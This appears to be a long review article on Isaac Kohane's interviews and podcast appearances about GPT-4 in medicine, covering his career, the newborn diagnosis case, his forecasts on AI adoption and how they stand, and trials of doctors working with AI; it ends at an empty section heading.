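# Isaac Kohane's interviews and podcast appearances on GPT-4 in medicine, 2023–2025

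## Kohane, GPT-4 and the interviews he gave

Isaac Kohane, who goes by Zak, is a physician and computer scientist. He chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School and edits NEJM AI, an offshoot of the New England Journal of Medicine about artificial intelligence in clinical care. In the autumn of 2022 he was one of a few outsiders to try GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. He wrote a book about it with Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, and Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist. Between April 2023 and December 2025 he explained his views to doctors, medical students, television viewers and podcast listeners, often telling the same stories with details that sometimes changed.

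### A skeptic's training

Kohane grew up in Geneva. In NEJM AI's *Medicine as a Knowledge Processing Discipline with Dr. Zak Kohane* (2024), an episode of the journal's podcast, he recalled reading about fifty science fiction novels a year and programming a pocket calculator to simulate a moon landing. He studied biology at Brown University, learned computing on the side and became the first in his family to go to medical school, in Boston. He was dismayed to find himself learning what he called "a noble trade" when he had wanted to be a scientist, so he left for a few years to earn a doctorate in computer science at MIT.

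His supervisor there, Peter Szolovits, ran a group that studied how doctors reach decisions. Kohane worked on how a program should represent the order of events in a patient's history. For example, jaundice that appears before a blood transfusion was not caused by it. Jaundice immediately afterwards suggests a reaction to the blood, and jaundice 45 days later suggests hepatitis.

In the 1980s, a confident time for AI, Kohane heard Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, describe how machine intelligence would emerge, but never understood how it would happen. The promises failed, and funding and interest declined in what researchers came to call an "AI winter", which Kohane thinks the field deserved. He went back to the hospital and trained as a pediatric endocrinologist, a specialist in children's hormone disorders.

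Kohane traces some of his impatience with medicine to his first day as a doctor. A newborn came in with a collapsed lung, and Kohane pumped oxygen by hand for about twelve hours before the baby died. Two months later, doctors next door had approval to use a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, which trials had just shown to work for that condition. Kohane concluded that medicine is fundamentally about processing knowledge, and that patients die when knowledge moves slowly. He therefore calls himself an "unapologetic accelerationist."

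He founded his Harvard department to gather people who shared that view. But when IBM began applying Watson, the program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to medicine, he and his colleagues spent a month or two wondering what its secret was and then decided that the medical claims were not real. He also co-wrote a New England Journal of Medicine paper on how machine learning might help doctors with diagnosis. Harvard Catalyst's *Can AI Help Doctors Diagnose Diseases?* links to a WBUR radio interview about that paper, which predates GPT-4.

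NEJM AI came out of the same caution. Eric Rubin and Jeffrey Drazen, the current and former editors of its parent journal, asked Kohane to run an AI journal, and he refused because he saw too few good papers that would interest clinicians. They asked again two years later, when image-recognition programs had matured, and he agreed. Kohane says the journal's first job is to find out which AI tools have clinical-grade validation, meaning evidence strong enough to justify using them in patient care.

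### What GPT-4 was

GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Once trained, it could converse and answer questions. The user typed a prompt, such as a question, a document to summarize or a role for the program to play. Several generations of newer models have since replaced it.

*The AI Revolution in Medicine*, by Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, was published in spring 2023. It introduces GPT-4 through an exchange about metformin, a diabetes drug. The user asks what the drug is, then who can take it, then what other options there are. GPT-4 lists other diabetes drugs, although the last question mentions neither metformin nor diabetes. Voice assistants of the time could not keep track of a conversation in this way. OpenAI had given GPT-4 no specialized medical training, yet in the book's tests it correctly answered more than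 90 percent of questions from the US medical licensing exam.

GPT-4 also presented false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. When Lee asked an early version how it knew so much about metformin, it replied that it had a master's degree in public health.

### The secret trial and the newborn

Lee first saw the system at the end of the summer of 2022, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, brought him into the project, code-named Davinci3. Both companies wanted to know what the system might mean for health care. Lee recalled at a book event, transcribed by Harvard's medical library, Countway, that by the autumn he had realized he did not know enough medicine to judge, and had thought of Kohane.

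Kohane described the call, which came before ChatGPT was released, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane* (2023). Lee said he had something to tell him, provided Kohane told nobody else, and that he had needed clearance from the top of the company to make the call. Kohane said at the Harvard event that he first wondered what game Lee was playing, because in the 1980s he had heard famous professors promise to change everything. Lee gave him a demonstration and then direct access.

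Kohane changed his mind after testing GPT-4 on a case from his own practice. Several years earlier, a nursery had called him to see a newborn with ambiguous genitalia. The baby had an opening at the base of the phallus, and Kohane could feel no testes. Such a child may be a boy whose genitals have not fully formed, or a girl who was exposed to high levels of male hormones before birth. Kohane typed the findings into GPT-4 and asked what to do next.

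The program's replies set out a workup that began with imaging, which can show whether a baby has a uterus, and moved on to hormone tests. Kohane entered the results at each stage. The exchange ended with a molecular diagnosis, 11-hydroxylase deficiency. Babies with this inherited condition lack an enzyme that the adrenal glands need to make the hormone cortisol. The raw materials build up and the glands turn them into male hormones, so a genetically female baby can look male at birth.

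Business Insider's *The newest version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam* (2023) called the diagnosis congenital adrenal hyperplasia, the name for a family of disorders, and put its frequency at 1 in 100,000. That figure fits the 11-hydroxylase form, but the family as a whole is several times as common.

Kohane added details to the scene in later tellings. In Harvard Gazette's *Machine healing* (2025), he also asks about genetic causes, biochemical pathways and what to tell the parents. At the Countway event, he described a disagreement in which the program produced a rare explanation to defend its position. Kohane replied that his own explanation was more probable, and the program's next answer agreed with his. He regretted that the public version argued less. In 2025, he told Lee and Goldberg in Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* that such arguments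 had made him trust the early system more.

Kohane said in 2023 that if he ran into 100 random doctors, he would be surprised if one could make the same diagnosis as GPT-4. That is a fair measure of how rare the knowledge is, but a lenient test of skill, since most doctors never evaluate such a baby. A pediatric endocrinologist can make the diagnosis, and Kohane wrote in the book that GPT-4 had made it "just as I would". The Gazette went further than Kohane, remarking that the case might have stumped even an experienced endocrinologist.

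Kohane also chose the case, knew the answer in advance and supplied every result. Medical textbooks describe the workup, and OpenAI had not disclosed what text it trained the model on, so the model may have seen the workup in training. The case therefore shows that a general-purpose program could hold an expert conversation through a chain of clinical decisions, which was new, but not how often it would succeed. Kohane ran hundreds of scenarios in those months, by his own count, and only a few appeared in the book.

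A lesser-known test better addresses the worry about memorized textbooks. Kohane leads the coordinating center of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of hospitals that take patients other doctors could not diagnose. He gave GPT-4 the mutated genes from one such patient and asked which was responsible. The gene it ranked first was the one his colleagues had already identified through laboratory work, including experiments in fruit flies. They had not published the result, so it is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Kohane said there were five candidate genes on The Cognitive Revolution and ten at the Countway event. The difference matters because a lucky guess is much less likely with ten.

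Kohane's reaction to GPT-4 was mixed from the start. Business Insider quoted a passage of the book in which he worried that millions of families would soon have access to GPT-4's medical expertise, and said he could not see how anyone would certify its advice as safe.

### Five years, ten years or thirty

Kohane has given three figures for how far off such ability had seemed. In the spring of 2023, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had expected it "maybe five years later". In March 2025, he told the Harvard Gazette that nobody in computer science who was honest with themselves would have predicted it within ten years. On the Microsoft podcast, also in 2025, he described it as something that "we thought was 30 years away".

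The five-year figure was Kohane's own forecast. The ten- and thirty-year figures describe what the field expected, so the figures need not conflict, although "we" would normally include the speaker. The five-year figure is the best evidence of what Kohane himself believed, because he gave it only about six months after he first saw the system. The figures he gave later make the system seem more surprising, and he cited no survey or published forecast for either.

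### The book and Microsoft's part in it

Lee wanted doctors to decide for themselves whether and how to use the technology, and thought a book would bring them up to speed. Kohane suggested bringing in Goldberg because he expected that he and Lee would write something unreadable on their own. She had known him for about 25 years as the person who talked her out of scientific hype, so her memory of him phoning at seven one morning, beside himself after trying Davinci3, is decent evidence that his enthusiasm was genuine and out of character.

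They wrote quickly. Lee said in 2023 that they had already started when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that the sudden urgency ruined their December holidays. Two years later he connected the decision to write with an email from a clinic that had begun using ChatGPT days after its release, though he said he could not remember the timing. Kohane wanted to reach doctors. He argued that patients would use these programs whatever the profession did, and he wanted doctors to lead.

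Microsoft gave Kohane his access to GPT-4, employs his co-author Lee and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose chief executive wrote the book's foreword. Lee said that Microsoft's public relations staff hated the project, and that he and his co-authors worried about seeming to sell Microsoft's technology. They state in a note to readers that Harvard Medical School, Microsoft and OpenAI had no editorial control. Lee and colleagues print many of GPT-4's mistakes, which supports the claim. But while they were writing, only people to whom the companies had given access could repeat their tests.

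### Where he spoke, and to whom

The interviews began before the book was widely on sale. In AI Breakfast's newsletter piece *Interview With Harvard Professor on AI in Medicine* (April 10, 2023), Kohane described having his third-year medical students experiment with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The following month, he gave plainer advice on using these programs at home in *The promises and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence in medicine*, a television segment by Yang, Corkery and Zahn. In a blunter talk, reported in Brown University's *Bioinformatics expert to med students* (2024), he likened students who ignore AI to people who left college in 1990 without learning to use a word processor.

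He also spoke to investors and health enthusiasts. Vijay Pande, who founded the health-care arm of the venture capital firm a16z, interviewed him for the firm about earlier hype cycles. The website of Peter Attia, a physician who hosts a popular podcast, carries a conversation with him on topics from the history of AI to robotic surgery.

The original broadcast date of one interview remains uncertain. Community Health Center, which produces the program *Conversations on Health Care*, has posted the interview twice. *NEJM’s 1st AI Editor on Tech’s Pluses & Minuses* (2023) gives the date as August 22, 2023, while *NEJM’s First AI Editor* (2024) gives it as August 22, 2024.

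In 2023 Kohane talked mostly about what the programs could do and why medicine needed a human in the loop, a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it. Later he talked more about alignment, by which he means whose interests a model's advice serves: the patient's, the doctor's, the hospital's or the insurer's. Alignment is the theme of Harvard Political Review's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* and of the talk in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025). He returned to NEJM AI's podcast in 2025 for *Health Care at the Breaking Point* and *What Values are in AI?* The latter also covers the spread of ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

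| Date | Outlet | Audience | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2023 | AI Breakfast | Newsletter readers who follow AI | Teach students to use the models and to double-check them |
| Early May 2023 | Countway Library | Harvard medical community | Doctors should lead, because patients will use AI anyway |
| May 11, 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution | Technology listeners | Every doctor should have this fallible assistant |
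| May 20, 2023 | PBS NewsHour, Yang and colleagues | General television viewers | Check cited sources, and ask a doctor before anything risky |
| August 22, 2023 or 2024 | *Conversations on Health Care*, Community Health Center | Health-care listeners | AI is old in medicine, but can now offer a second opinion |
| January 2, 2024 | Grand Rounds, first episode, NEJM AI | Doctors and AI researchers | Medicine processes knowledge, and does it too slowly |
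| January 24, 2024 | Brown University | Medical students and teachers | Learn to use AI now |
| January 15, 2025 | Grand Rounds, second episode, NEJM AI | Doctors and AI researchers | AI arrives in a health system under severe strain |
| March 2025 | Harvard Gazette | University and general readers | Instant second opinions will improve care |
| May 2025 | Harvard Magazine | Report of a talk to health-care innovators | The same case gets different advice from a different role |
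| 2025 | First co-author roundtable, Microsoft Research | Health and technology listeners | A model's values worry him more than its hallucinations |
| July 2025 or later | Second co-author roundtable, Microsoft Research | Health and technology listeners | Hopes for the future of AI in health |
| December 17, 2025 | Grand Rounds, third episode, NEJM AI | Doctors and AI researchers | Models have built-in preferences that no regulator examines |
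| Undated | a16z | Investors and founders | This wave of AI could reshape the clinic |
| Undated | Peter Attia MD | Health-minded general listeners | AI will change imaging, early diagnosis and perhaps surgery |
| Undated | Harvard Political Review | Students interested in policy | Disclose what models learn from and whose values they serve |

Kohane recorded his first Grand Rounds episode at the end of 2023, as a review of the podcast's first year. Its hosts, Raj Manrai and Andrew Beam, did their postdoctoral research in his laboratory and are deputy editors of the journal he runs. They open by praising him, he brings Scotch, and they thank Microsoft among their sponsors. Lee hosts the Microsoft roundtables. These conversations include a lot of biography and are candid about medicine's failings, but nobody in them has much reason to challenge him. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution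 is also enthusiastic about GPT-4, but he did argue with Kohane over whether a large trial could show that it makes patients healthier.

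## How quickly AI would enter medical practice

Kohane predicted that doctors and patients would soon use AI, that hospitals and insurers would install it, and that it would make patients healthier and help researchers find better drugs. He sometimes made all these predictions in a single answer. Doctors and patients adopted AI about as fast as he predicted. Hospitals have gone furthest with software for notes and billing. Kohane doubts that patients' health has measurably improved, and his main predictions about drugs are for 2028 or later.

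### The dates he gave

Kohane told Yang and colleagues in May 2023 that both patients and doctors had begun using ChatGPT after its release. In December 2023, on *Episode 36* of the biotech podcast Few & Far Between, he said doctors were using the models on their phones "in a slightly subversive fashion", without their hospitals' support. He expected the models to be used more within a year for patients whose illnesses no one had been able to diagnose.

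Kohane expected institutions to use AI first for hospital billing and insurance payments. He told The Cognitive Revolution in spring 2023 that he had realized within days of trying GPT-4 that it would transform both. He expected them to use it next for clinic notes, through ambient documentation that also drew on the patient's earlier records. He also thought hospitals would soon connect the models to data about their own patients, because advice that suits one population can fail in another.

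Kohane saw paperwork as a large target for AI. He said on PBS that administration made up 30 percent of health costs, and in the December interview he said 25 percent, citing no source for either figure. By December, he said, insurers were already using models to judge which requests for payment were likely to succeed, and hospitals were replacing staff who searched for billing codes that paid more. He thought software would handle at least 90 percent of this work and pass the hard cases to people.

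Kohane thought clinical use would take longer, with hospitals needing at least two to three years to offer the models for diagnosis, partly because their lawyers would have to consider liability. He expected that in four to five years, nurse practitioners and physician assistants would use AI to match or even beat primary care doctors. In his example, a technician could take an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), software trained on a million others could interpret it, and a physician assistant could then manage the patient's heart failure without a cardiologist.

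Kohane's longest-range forecasts, all from spring 2023, were about discovery. He predicted that within five years, drug companies would be much better at picking which of their candidate drugs would work with the fewest side effects, by combining hospital data on how diseases progress with protein structures predicted by systems like DeepMind's AlphaFold. In five to ten years, scientists would be able to simulate something like a cell. In ten to fifteen years, or perhaps sooner, a doctor would enter a patient's mutations and those in the patient's tumor, and a program would identify the right drug or, if none existed, the right drug to develop. Kohane called this last prediction "the best science fiction outcome". He also gave PBS a five-year figure for new treatments and faster drug discovery, but Yang had asked what people in the field hoped for, so that figure is weaker evidence of what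 Kohane expected.

All these numbers seem inconsistent with what he told NEJM AI at the end of 2023. He said that progress was exponential and nobody knew the exponent, so people should be "extremely reluctant to make any prediction". He then predicted that hallucinations would matter less the following year, and that it would become legitimate to ask why a doctor facing an uncertain case had not given the patient an AI second opinion. He called this "a next year question" rather than one for ten years' time.

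### Why he expected use to outrun approval

Kohane's argument starts from a shortage of doctors. *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes To Drive AI* (Shaywitz, 2024), a column about his interview with Peter Attia, quotes Kohane as saying that he asks around medical schools who is going into primary care and finds "almost nobody". The columnist, David Shaywitz, is affiliated with Kohane's department. In 2025, Kohane told Microsoft Research that even young doctors training at Massachusetts General Hospital could not find a primary care doctor, and that his own specialty was filling only half its training places.

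His next premise is that medicine is slow to use knowledge. He told Attia that most clinicians he knows lack what he used to call the "Google Reflex", the habit of looking up whatever puzzles them. His strongest example is the newborn whose treatment was approved two months too late. On NEJM AI's podcast he added that the treatment was expensive and needed two technicians, and that the hospital had been deciding whether to offer it before insurers would pay for it. He thinks delays like this kill thousands of Americans a year.

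The story justifies impatience with hospitals, but it is weaker evidence that AI would speed them up. By Kohane's account, the baby needed a finished trial, a budget and staff, and a program that answers medical questions would have supplied none of them. Kohane concluded that medicine already had many good ideas but still had to test them, which is an argument for faster trials.

The last premise is that doctors and patients already use the tools. By December 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved well over 500 AI products, mostly for medical images, but no large language model. People were using language models anyway. If care is scarce and slow and a free program offers immediate answers, people will not wait for a regulator. This part of the argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish whether hospitals will install the programs or whether the answers are good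 enough to improve anyone's health.

Kohane gave several reasons to expect hospitals to adopt AI slowly. After hearing how two Californian health systems were introducing it, he said that every use would need institutional review and that it would be hard to move fast. Hospitals also have high revenue but thin margins, so a failed experiment can push them into loss, and he said they adopt new technology only when it immediately brings in income. He expected professionals to resist too, with demands that insurers refuse to pay for an echocardiogram unless a cardiologist had seen it. He pictured a surgeon's annoyance when a patient gets five reasons from a language model to consider alternatives to the operation, then takes those reasons to another doctor. He also worried that hospitals would block new companies from accessing patients' records.

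In December 2023 Kohane agreed with his host, Chris O'Brien, that none of these obstacles was technical. He said healthcare needed its own Elon Musk, and he was surprised that Amazon, which owns the primary care company One Medical, had not already combined AI with One Medical's nurse practitioners. He was more hopeful when he spoke with Attia in 2024, and predicted that within ten years at least one company would build a business on patients' legal right to their own data.

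### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

| Forecast | Made | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI use for undiagnosed patients | December 2023 | End of 2024 | Borne out, though mostly through patients |
| People ask why a doctor withheld an AI second opinion | December 2023 | End of 2024 | Borne out as a question, not as a rule |
| Billing and paperwork change first | Spring 2023 | No date | Borne out |
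| AI drafts clinic notes | Spring 2023 | "Next" | Borne out |
| Software does 90 percent of billing work | December 2023 | No date | Not yet due; he gave no measurement |
| Models draw on each hospital's own data | Spring 2023 | "Relatively soon" | Not borne out by early 2026 |
| Hospitals offer language models for diagnosis | December 2023 | December 2025 to December 2026, at the earliest | Not borne out by early 2026, beyond pilots |
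| Image-reading specialties feel AI first | 2024 | No date | Not borne out by December 2025 |
| AI-aided nurse practitioners match primary care doctors | December 2023 | December 2027 to December 2028 | Not yet due |
| A company succeeds using patients' right to their data | 2024 | 2034 | Not yet due |
| Much better choice of drug candidates | Spring 2023 | Spring 2028 | Not yet due |
| A simulated cell | Spring 2023 | 2028 to 2033 | Not yet due; he now sounds more doubtful |
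| A drug chosen or designed for one patient's cancer | Spring 2023 | 2033 to 2038 | Not yet due |

### Phones before hospitals

Kohane graded some of his own predictions in Few & Far Between's *Episode 69* (2026), which O'Brien recorded in February and released in March. He gave himself "full credit" for predicting that AI would become a doctor's copilot. He said that over half of American doctors, and 70 to 80 percent of young ones, were using leading models every day to make decisions. Most were logging in individually to OpenEvidence, a medical search service that began as a thin layer on top of GPT-4.

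Those figures are open to doubt. Kohane said he had good documented evidence that he had been right, but he named no survey, and saying that doctors use a model every day to make decisions is a much stronger claim than saying they have tried one. The publisher of his journal has also licensed articles to OpenEvidence, although he said he had no part in the deal. The general picture is easier to believe than the percentages. Sara Murray, who leads AI at the University of California, San Francisco's health system and oversees its introduction there, said in a clip on the Microsoft podcast that she gives ChatGPT complex cases on her ward rounds.

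In spring 2023, Kohane described an assistant that would listen to the visit, read the record and interrupt to point out what the doctor had missed. A doctor using OpenEvidence, by contrast, has to notice a problem before typing a question. In 2025, Kohane complained that software already listening to consultations was not yet doing enough to prompt doctors to consider other possibilities. He was right that doctors would use AI, but the particular tool he had in mind had not become routine.

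Hospitals were further behind. In a December 2025 lecture at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, he described AI in clinical care as still new or in pilots, while administrative use had spread more comfortably, according to Mount Sinai's report. Early in 2026 he said doctors had left hospital administrators behind completely. He had said hospitals would need "at least" two to three years, so it is hard to fault his forecast as too early, but he had underestimated how long doctors would keep working around hospitals.

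In the same lecture, he changed his account of where clinical AI would arrive first. In 2023 and 2024 he had stressed places with too few doctors, but he now expected the first adoptions in "specialized high-end services", such as concierge medicine, primary care and cancer care. Primary care appears in both accounts, but concierge patients pay thousands of dollars a year to escape the shortage. The new forecast fits his earlier comments about money better than his earlier argument about the shortage of doctors.

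There were early signs of the cheaper care Kohane had wanted. In the 2026 interview he praised Doctronic, a company that offers a free AI consultation and then, for $36, a remote appointment with a doctor who has the details. In one US state its software could also renew certain prescriptions without a doctor, after checking the patient's other drugs. Kohane could imagine routine blood pressure follow-ups being handled the same way. But his forecast was about nurse practitioners doing the doctor's job with AI, and Doctronic gives some of the doctor's tasks to software, so the forecast remains untested.

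AI second opinions have made less progress toward becoming a professional duty. By 2025 Kohane was calling it "moral malpractice" not to consult GPT-4 about the genetics of a relative's cancer, and Goldberg was asking why hospitals had not made AI part of normal care. But at Mount Sinai Kohane still said AI would "eventually" become a requirement for safe practice. He had made only the modest prediction that the question would become legitimate.

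### Notes, bills and scans

Ambient documentation is the clearest success Kohane describes. At the end of 2023, doctors with 15 years' experience were telling him that for the first time in their careers they were looking at patients while talking to them. In 2025 he said he did not think he had seen any technology spread faster. Hospitals adopted it even though insurers paid them nothing extra for it, an exception to his rule that hospitals buy only what brings in income. According to NEJM AI's summary of his December 2025 episode, he attributes its spread to clinicians being happier with the software, even though it has not made them more accurate or able to see more patients.

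It is less clear whether the software saves time. On the Microsoft podcast, Kohane said that trials had found no time savings. Goldberg replied that many doctors had told her it cut "pajama time", the time they spend finishing notes at home. She had also watched a doctor test two products on a patient who chatted for half an hour about vacations and other things, and both products picked out what was medically relevant. Her stories show that the software can work well and that some doctors feel relieved. Trials are better evidence about time, because doctors who enjoy a tool may overestimate how much time it saves.

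Kohane suggested that doctors in the trials had checked their notes unusually carefully because they knew researchers were watching. He expected them to check much less in ordinary use, "for the better and for the worse". If he is right, some of the time saved will come from doctors reading the drafts less closely, which weakens the check that he says makes the software safe.

Billing has moved as Kohane predicted. The December 2025 summary names reimbursement as the area where AI is spreading fastest, well ahead of image reading in radiology and dermatology. This fits poorly with his conversation with Attia the year before, when he agreed with Attia that AI would affect image-reading specialties first and primary care later, although he thought the shortage of doctors was more pressing. Radiology had approved products and published results, but those products were not widely used, while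 language models were widely used without approval. FDA approval was a poor guide to what doctors would use, and Kohane's remark about hospitals and income was a better one.

His forecast about hospital data has fared worst. In 2026 he said the technology for learning from health systems' records was "not quite there yet", because even ten million records may be too few and the larger collections vary in quality. He had ruled out this kind of technical obstacle in 2023.

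### Whether patients are better off

In the second of his 2025 conversations with Lee and Goldberg for Microsoft Research, Kohane said he would be surprised if AI had yet measurably improved quality across a whole health system. Making doctors faster does not necessarily make patients healthier, he explained, because improving one step does little if another fails. A patient can have an expensive heart transplant, go home without blood thinners and then have a stroke. Most coordination failures in medicine lie outside any single doctor's control.

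Measuring an improvement would be hard. When Nathan Labenz pressed him in 2023 to support a large trial, Kohane replied that conversations with GPT-4 can cover any area of medicine, so a trial might need hundreds of thousands of patients. He added that results from Boston might not hold in China, the model would change before the trial ended, and patients in the comparison group would use it anyway. Because of these difficulties, a lack of measured gains does not prove there are none, but it still leaves him without evidence for the claim that matters most. He said he would be persuaded by a hospital showing fewer readmissions, complications and errors after a year of using AI.

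### Drugs, cells and cancer

Kohane's five-year forecast for choosing drug candidates runs to spring 2028. In 2025 he conceded that no AI-discovered drug had yet succeeded in a phase III trial, the large final test of whether a drug works and is safe. By early 2026 he had noticed the drug industry shift from skepticism to optimism. Companies were using AI to prepare trial documents and to predict whether an antibody solution would be thin enough to run through a drip. He thought AI was most influential in deciding which drugs to back after phase I, the first safety tests in people. He also expected some drugs that AI had helped select to succeed in phase II, "perhaps this year".

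Kohane has become more cautious about how soon a cell could be simulated. In 2023 he thought it would be possible in five to ten years. In 2025, when Lee played him a clip of the cardiologist Eric Topol promising a virtual cell within ten years, Kohane said "my horizon is not the same as his". He explained that most people who talk about virtual cells mean predicting how gene activity changes when something disturbs the cell, which leaves out most of the cell's machinery. He did not mention his earlier estimate, and he may have had a looser idea of a simulation in mind when he made it.

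The forecast of a personal cancer drug covers both choosing an existing drug and designing a new one, and the first looks much closer. Kohane told Lee and Goldberg about his former student Atul Butte, who had a rare tumor. When Kohane gave GPT-4 the diagnosis and the mutations and asked about treatment, its answer was that the diagnosis might be wrong, because those mutations were not typical of that tumor. The diagnosis was wrong, and Butte's doctors changed the treatment. This is a single case, and GPT-4 found an error rather than choosing a drug, but it used the kind of information that the forecast depends on.

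Kohane was more cautious about using AI to design new drugs, saying in 2026 that cancer is "so much smarter" than any AI model. He said that halving the deaths from one major cancer in five years would be an outstanding victory. He thought this was possible but was "not super optimistic".

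## Supervision by doctors and direct use by patients

Kohane wrote in the 2023 book that GPT-4 performed "better than many doctors I've observed." He also wrote that, for the foreseeable future, nobody could use it in medical settings without direct human supervision. On The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz read him both sentences and asked how he reconciled them.

Kohane answered that passing an exam means less for a program than for a person. Examiners don't test medical students for common sense or for sharing most people's values because they assume students have both, but nobody could assume that of GPT-4. In his experience, it could discuss a complicated case like an expert and then, when the stakes were high, argue for a mistaken point or overlook something that mattered to him.

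Kohane gives the example of a patient with a new cancer diagnosis who has a wedding to attend in six months. The treatment most likely to give the patient an extra year may not be the one most likely to get them to the wedding in good health, and some patients would choose the wedding. He thought a doctor could discuss that choice with the patient but GPT-4 could not.

This reconciles the two claims, since a program can have more medical knowledge than a doctor and still be unsafe on its own. But the example is weaker than it looks, because a patient could tell the program about the wedding. The danger is greater when the patient doesn't think to mention it and the program doesn't prompt for it, though hurried doctors don't always ask either.

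### Four ways of fitting AI into medicine

The book describes four approaches, which Kohane and Labenz went through in turn: the trial, the trainee, the partner and the torchbearer.

Kohane thinks testing AI in trials, as if it were a drug, works for narrow tools such as a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, because researchers can choose patients with a cough and decide in advance what counts as success. He rejected this approach for GPT-4 because its conversations range too widely. Labenz wasn't persuaded and recalled an old experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave some people free health care and compared them with others over several years. He suggested doing the same with GPT-4 to see who was healthier.

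Kohane replied that if one health system had GPT-4 and another had only good doctors, nobody could tell whether the program or some other difference between the systems had produced the result. That is a good objection to comparing two health systems, but it is weak against assigning the program at random across many clinics or doctors, which would tend to even out such differences. RAND assigned families to insurance plans at random for that reason.

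The trainee approach tests AI with the exams that doctors take. Kohane told Few & Far Between in December 2023 that in two years models had gone from matching the worst doctors on the medical boards to beating 90 percent of all doctors. He also said that the boards don't have much to do with being a good doctor.

By 2025, Kohane was more open to a version of this approach. On the Microsoft Research podcast, Peter Lee raised a proposal to regulate AI as if it were a licensed clinician, but rejected it because licensing assumes a human being, as Kohane had argued in 2023. Kohane replied that licensing humans has gaps too. Doctors who often handle high-risk deliveries get better results than those who rarely do, yet nobody requires a minimum number or tells patients about it. He said that perhaps AI should work under supervision until "it's done a thousand of them," and then alone, but added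 that nobody yet had a suitable place to test this. In 2023 he had wanted a human in the loop until the models themselves looked quite different, whereas he now suggested that a good enough record might be sufficient.

Kohane preferred the partner approach, which he based on a custom from his training. After clinic, the doctors would go over that afternoon's patients together and try to find fault with each other's decisions. Sometimes one of them would realize he had forgotten something and phone the patient. Financial pressure has since ended these meetings, and Kohane wanted to replace them with an AI assistant that would listen in on visits. It might point out that a patient had already had a test, or that a newer drug was more effective and less toxic. The doctor could take the advice or tell the assistant to be quiet.

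In the torchbearer approach, AI makes discoveries that doctors then follow. According to the 2023 book, GPT-4 could not come up with treatment ideas on its own that were likely to succeed in clinical trials. Kohane explained that the model was strong on subjects people had written a lot about but had little material to learn from on other subjects. He thought it could still help at the edge of existing knowledge, as it had when it ranked candidate genes for an undiagnosed patient.

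### Would AI lift the weaker doctors?

Kohane likes the old joke that the person who graduates at the bottom of the medical school class is still called "doctor." He told Labenz that GPT-4 could bring the worse half of doctors much closer to the better half, and he thought this alone would be a huge improvement in health care.

In the same answer he said that people who know more get more out of GPT-4 because they ask better questions. If so, the best doctors might gain the most, and the gap between them and other doctors could widen. His earlier claim is more plausible for an assistant that offers advice unprompted than for one that depends on good questions.

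The best-known trial gives the claim little support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score, which covered the doctors' reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had written, scored 92 percent.

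The doctors had access to a program that outperformed them, but it barely helped them. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and one of the trial's senior authors, was a guest on NEJM AI Grand Rounds in October 2025, and the episode summary describes his recent studies as challenging the belief that people and computers always do better together. The trial raises a difficulty for Kohane's partner approach, because a doctor who overrules correct advice makes care worse. But it hardly tests his reason for wanting supervision, because the written cases gave doctors the relevant facts already organized, and their main task was diagnosis, not working out which treatment a particular patient would want.

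Results were better when the task was deciding what to do for a patient. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomized 92 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were not measurably different from those of GPT-4 alone.

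Neither trial establishes that weaker doctors gain more than stronger ones. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested this idea directly in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The lower performers did not consistently benefit, and wrong predictions from the software made radiologists perform worse. This counts against the idea, though the result may not carry over to language models because the study used image-reading software.

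The closest thing to both Labenz's trial and Kohane's partner was a study in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. The assistant, built on GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, checked the record during the visit and displayed a warning when it found a possible problem. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. When patients later reported whether they felt better, the two groups did not differ significantly.

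OpenAI, which makes the model, helped run the study, so independent researchers should repeat it. Still, it is the best evidence for the kind of assistant Kohane described. It also supports both sides of his argument with Labenz, because a broad comparison was feasible and a gain in health was hard to detect.

Some people now want AI to care for patients without a doctor. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy scholar, and Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors or doctors using AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji replied that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. Hospitals have long measured both patients' results and whether staff follow the steps associated with good results. Scores on written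 cases measure only the steps, and in Nairobi the steps improved with no clear change in how patients felt.

Kohane has another argument for keeping both clinicians and machines involved. According to the summary of his December 2025 interview on NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he thinks they make mistakes for different reasons. If so, each could catch errors the other misses, and a good partnership should do better than either alone. But the doctor has to know when to defer to the machine, and the first of the Goh trials suggests that many don't.

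### Whether doctors keep checking

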